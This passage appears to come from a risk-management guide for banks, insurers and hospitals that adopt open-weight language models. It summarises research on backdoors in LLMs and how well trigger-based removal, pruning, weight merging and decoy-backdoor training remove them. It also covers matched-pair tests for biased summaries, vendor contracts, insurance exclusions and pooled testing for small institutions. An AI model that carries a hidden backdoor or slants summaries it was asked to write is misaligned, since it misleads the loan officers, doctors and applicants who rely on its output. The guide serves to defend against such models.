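| Pinned versions | Unannounced changes to the model | Problems already in the approved version |

A subtly biased summary passes nearly all of these controls. Suppose a model describes loan applicants who use a certain supplier as "established" and similar applicants who don't as "untested". The model has sent no data out, exceeded no permissions and broken no format rules, and the loan officer who approves the result is relying on the biased text. A model that always mentions one drug's benefits first could influence treatment in the same way.

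Matched pairs are the best check for this kind of bias, but only if the testers vary the right detail. The institution can also have a second model, from an unrelated developer, summarize a sample of the same files, and then have a person read any files where the two summaries differ. This roughly doubles the computing needed for the sample, and it would miss a bias that both models share, perhaps because one was trained on the other's answers. For decisions with large consequences, the safest course is for the model to point to passages in the original file and for the loan officer or doctor to read them before deciding, although this gives up some of the time saved.

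### Can an institution remove a backdoor it hasn't found?

The simplest way to try to remove a backdoor is to train the model further on clean examples. Cui, Han and colleagues (2025) found in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* that typical backdoors lost 50 to 70 percent of their effect after several rounds of this training, but that one designed to last kept more than 99 percent. Researchers have therefore tried more targeted methods.

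*Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (Kim, Lampos and Drayson, 2026) describes a way to remove a backdoor whose trigger is known. The researchers average the model's activations with and without the trigger, then subtract one average from the other to get a direction that represents the backdoor. They then edit the weights so that the edited layers can no longer add anything in that direction. This direction overlapped with those the model uses to refuse harmful requests. In one test, removing it without protecting the refusals raised the share of harmful answers by 14 percentage points, compared with 6 when the researchers protected them.

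The pruning method in *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* doesn't need the original trigger. It searches for any text that makes the model answer harmful requests, identifies the neurons that react to that text, and weakens about 0.1 percent of the model's neurons. But the defender has to know what the backdoor does. The tests covered only backdoors that unlock harmful answers, so an insurer would have to adapt the search to find text that makes a model approve false claims.

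*Lethe* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2025) dilutes a backdoor by training a clean model on a small set of trusted examples and merging its weights with the suspect model's. It assumes that the user gave the original model and the training data to an outside company, which returned a tampered version. That could apply to an insurer that hires a contractor to train its model, but not to a bank that downloads Qwen and has no cleaner version to merge with it.

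For models that handle images, such as photographs of damaged cars, *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) reports a method for removing backdoors that needs only 64 clean samples. In the same tests, ordinary fine-tuning sometimes harmed the model. In one case it removed the backdoor but cut the model's score on its normal task from 84 to 9.

*Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment closest to a downloader's position. The defender, who knows nothing about the original backdoor, plants a second one with a known trigger and then trains the model to ignore that trigger, hoping to remove both backdoors. Planting the second backdoor erased the first in about 56 percent of 115 experiments. In some of the others, the original trigger still worked but set off the defender's planted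 action instead. Training the model to ignore the known trigger then removed most of what was left.

| Study | Attack success before | After fine-tuning on clean or safety data | After the study's method | What the defender needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues, two models | 99% on both | 69% and 65% | 1.7% and 5.0% | The trigger |
| *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, five models | 65% on average | With safety data: 54% and 53% on two Llama models, 1 to 3% on the rest | 2.9% on average | The kind of harm |
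| Chen and colleagues, classification tasks | 57 to 100% | 0 to 100% | Below 7% | A clean original and some trusted data |
| *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions*, two models | Not comparable | Above 83% for five of six attacks in one setting | 0% | 64 clean samples |
| Huang and colleagues, one model | About 100% | Not tested | Below 5% in 35 of 40 cases | Nothing about the backdoor |

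A bank cannot count on its own training to remove a backdoor from a model. The fine-tuning column shows that fine-tuning almost eliminated some backdoors but hardly affected others, and the bank would not know which kind it had.

The treatment in the last row is promising but has limits. The researchers tested it on only one 8-billion-weight model, using backdoors they had planted by fine-tuning. When they planted up to four at once, the first stage erased only about 36 percent. Traces of the original trigger also remained in the model's internal activity after its behaviour had returned to normal. *Backdoor in the Loop* (2026) reports that a similar treatment failed on a search model, which finds documents for an assistant, and that fine-tuning and pruning failed too.

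A bank that suspects a model has a backdoor but doesn't know the trigger can't confirm that removal worked, because it can't test the trigger before and after. Removal also changes the weights, so the bank has to repeat its tests, as NIST advises for any model fine-tuned from a third party's. If a better source exists, switching to it is simpler. Removal makes more sense after an incident has revealed the trigger. An insurer that had found the phrase behind a series of false claims could edit the model, block the phrase, and keep using the model under tighter limits while it tested a replacement, which can take months.

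### Contracts, indemnities and insurance

Most banks have little leverage over the companies that sell them models. In ProSight's 2026 survey, only 2 percent said vendors did very well or extremely well at describing the opaque parts of their models, and 96 percent had not ended any vendor relationship over model risk problems in three years. Stronger contract language may help. ProSight's *Banks Push for Clarity on Outsourced Models*, which covers the 2025 survey, reports that banks with such language were nearly three times as likely to get useful disclosures. Some of that difference may reflect bargaining power, since a large bank can obtain both stronger contracts and better disclosures. One respondent said a vendor with most of the market "may just say no".

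Besides the answers about the model's origins, a contract for a product with embedded weights should cover:

- **Changes.** The vendor gives notice before it replaces the base model and keeps the old version available long enough for the customer to test the new one.
- **Testing.** The customer or an independent tester may test the product, including with hidden instructions and matched pairs.
- **Incidents.** The vendor reports serious flaws in the base model within a fixed time, even if someone else discovered them.
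- **Liability.** The contract says who pays for false payments, leaked data and repairs to past decisions. It should mention hidden behaviour in the weights explicitly, so that the vendor cannot blame a developer with whom the customer has no contract.
- **Exit.** The customer gets its data, logs and test results in a usable form, and help during the move.

An indemnity is a promise to cover another party's losses. AI vendors most often offer one for copyright claims, and it may exclude customers who have modified the model. A cloud provider's indemnity may cover its own models but not the open-weight ones it hosts. The vendor also needs enough money to pay. Suppose a start-up with $2 million in the bank offers an insurer unlimited indemnity for a claims agent that pays out $50,000 a day. Forty days of wrong payouts would use up all the start-up's money. The insurer should ask what insurance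 the start-up has, and set the agent's limits as though the indemnity did not exist.

The institution's own insurance may not cover the remaining losses. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a broader AI exclusion for directors' and professional liability cover. Even without such an exclusion, a policy may not apply. Cyber insurance often depends on a security breach, and crime insurance on particular kinds of fraud, but a biased credit summary may involve neither. Before approving a tier 3 or tier 4 use, the institution should describe two or three specific losses to its broker and ask for a written answer on whether each is covered. A bank that downloads the weights itself has no vendor to claim against, so it must pay for any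 loss its insurance excludes.

*Banks urged to track vendor AI use, before it's too late*, published by WatersTechnology, quotes a veteran risk manager who calls contract terms and exit plans crucial safeguards. For a self-hosted model, the exit plan is mostly technical. The bank keeps the approved files, instructions and test cases together, and avoids writing software that works with only one model. Once a year, it runs the same test cases through a possible replacement. The plan should also name who can switch the model off at night, because a committee that meets monthly cannot respond to a leak in time.

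### What can a small bank or rural hospital do?

A community bank with one security officer can't run auditing games or train reference models. American Banker's *Treasury issues new AI risk tools for banks* reports one observer's doubt that small and midsize firms can reasonably manage third-party AI risk at all. According to Cooley's *US Treasury Releases New AI Risk Management Resources for Financial Institutions*, the Treasury's framework starts with a questionnaire about how far an institution has adopted AI, and sorts its control objectives by stage. That helps somewhat, because a bank at an early stage doesn't have to begin with all 230 objectives.

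Sharing the work would help most, because one laboratory could do the intake checks, general tests and scans for everyone who downloads the same release. If 30 banks split a $150,000 bill, each would pay $5,000. The laboratory's report would have to list every failure, and give the file hashes and settings so that a bank could confirm it was running the model as tested. A state banking association or a hospital network could organise this, though no such service for open weights appears to be well established.

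Some of the work can't be shared, because a laboratory wouldn't know likely triggers such as the names of a bank's largest customers or the way a hospital's doctors dictate. Each member would still have to run perhaps a few hundred of its own cases, which a small team could do in a week or two. Sharing also encourages members to choose the same model, so one missed flaw would affect them all. The group could reduce that risk by approving two models from unrelated developers.

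The other option is to use a cloud provider or an established vendor. A provider that signs a business associate agreement and keeps its servers patched may protect a rural hospital's patient data better than a server the hospital runs itself. The provider can also supply logging, access controls and fixed model versions. It is unlikely to vouch for the weights, so the hospital still has to ask which model the provider is using and test the drafts on its own recordings.

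Small institutions can also reduce the risk by limiting what they use a model for. A 25-bed hospital could let a model draft appointment letters but wait to use it for clinical notes until a larger hospital has published its results with the same version. A small insurer could let a model sort incoming claims into queues but not recommend payment. Both would give up some savings, but they could manage the remaining risk with tier 1 or tier 2 checks and their existing staff.
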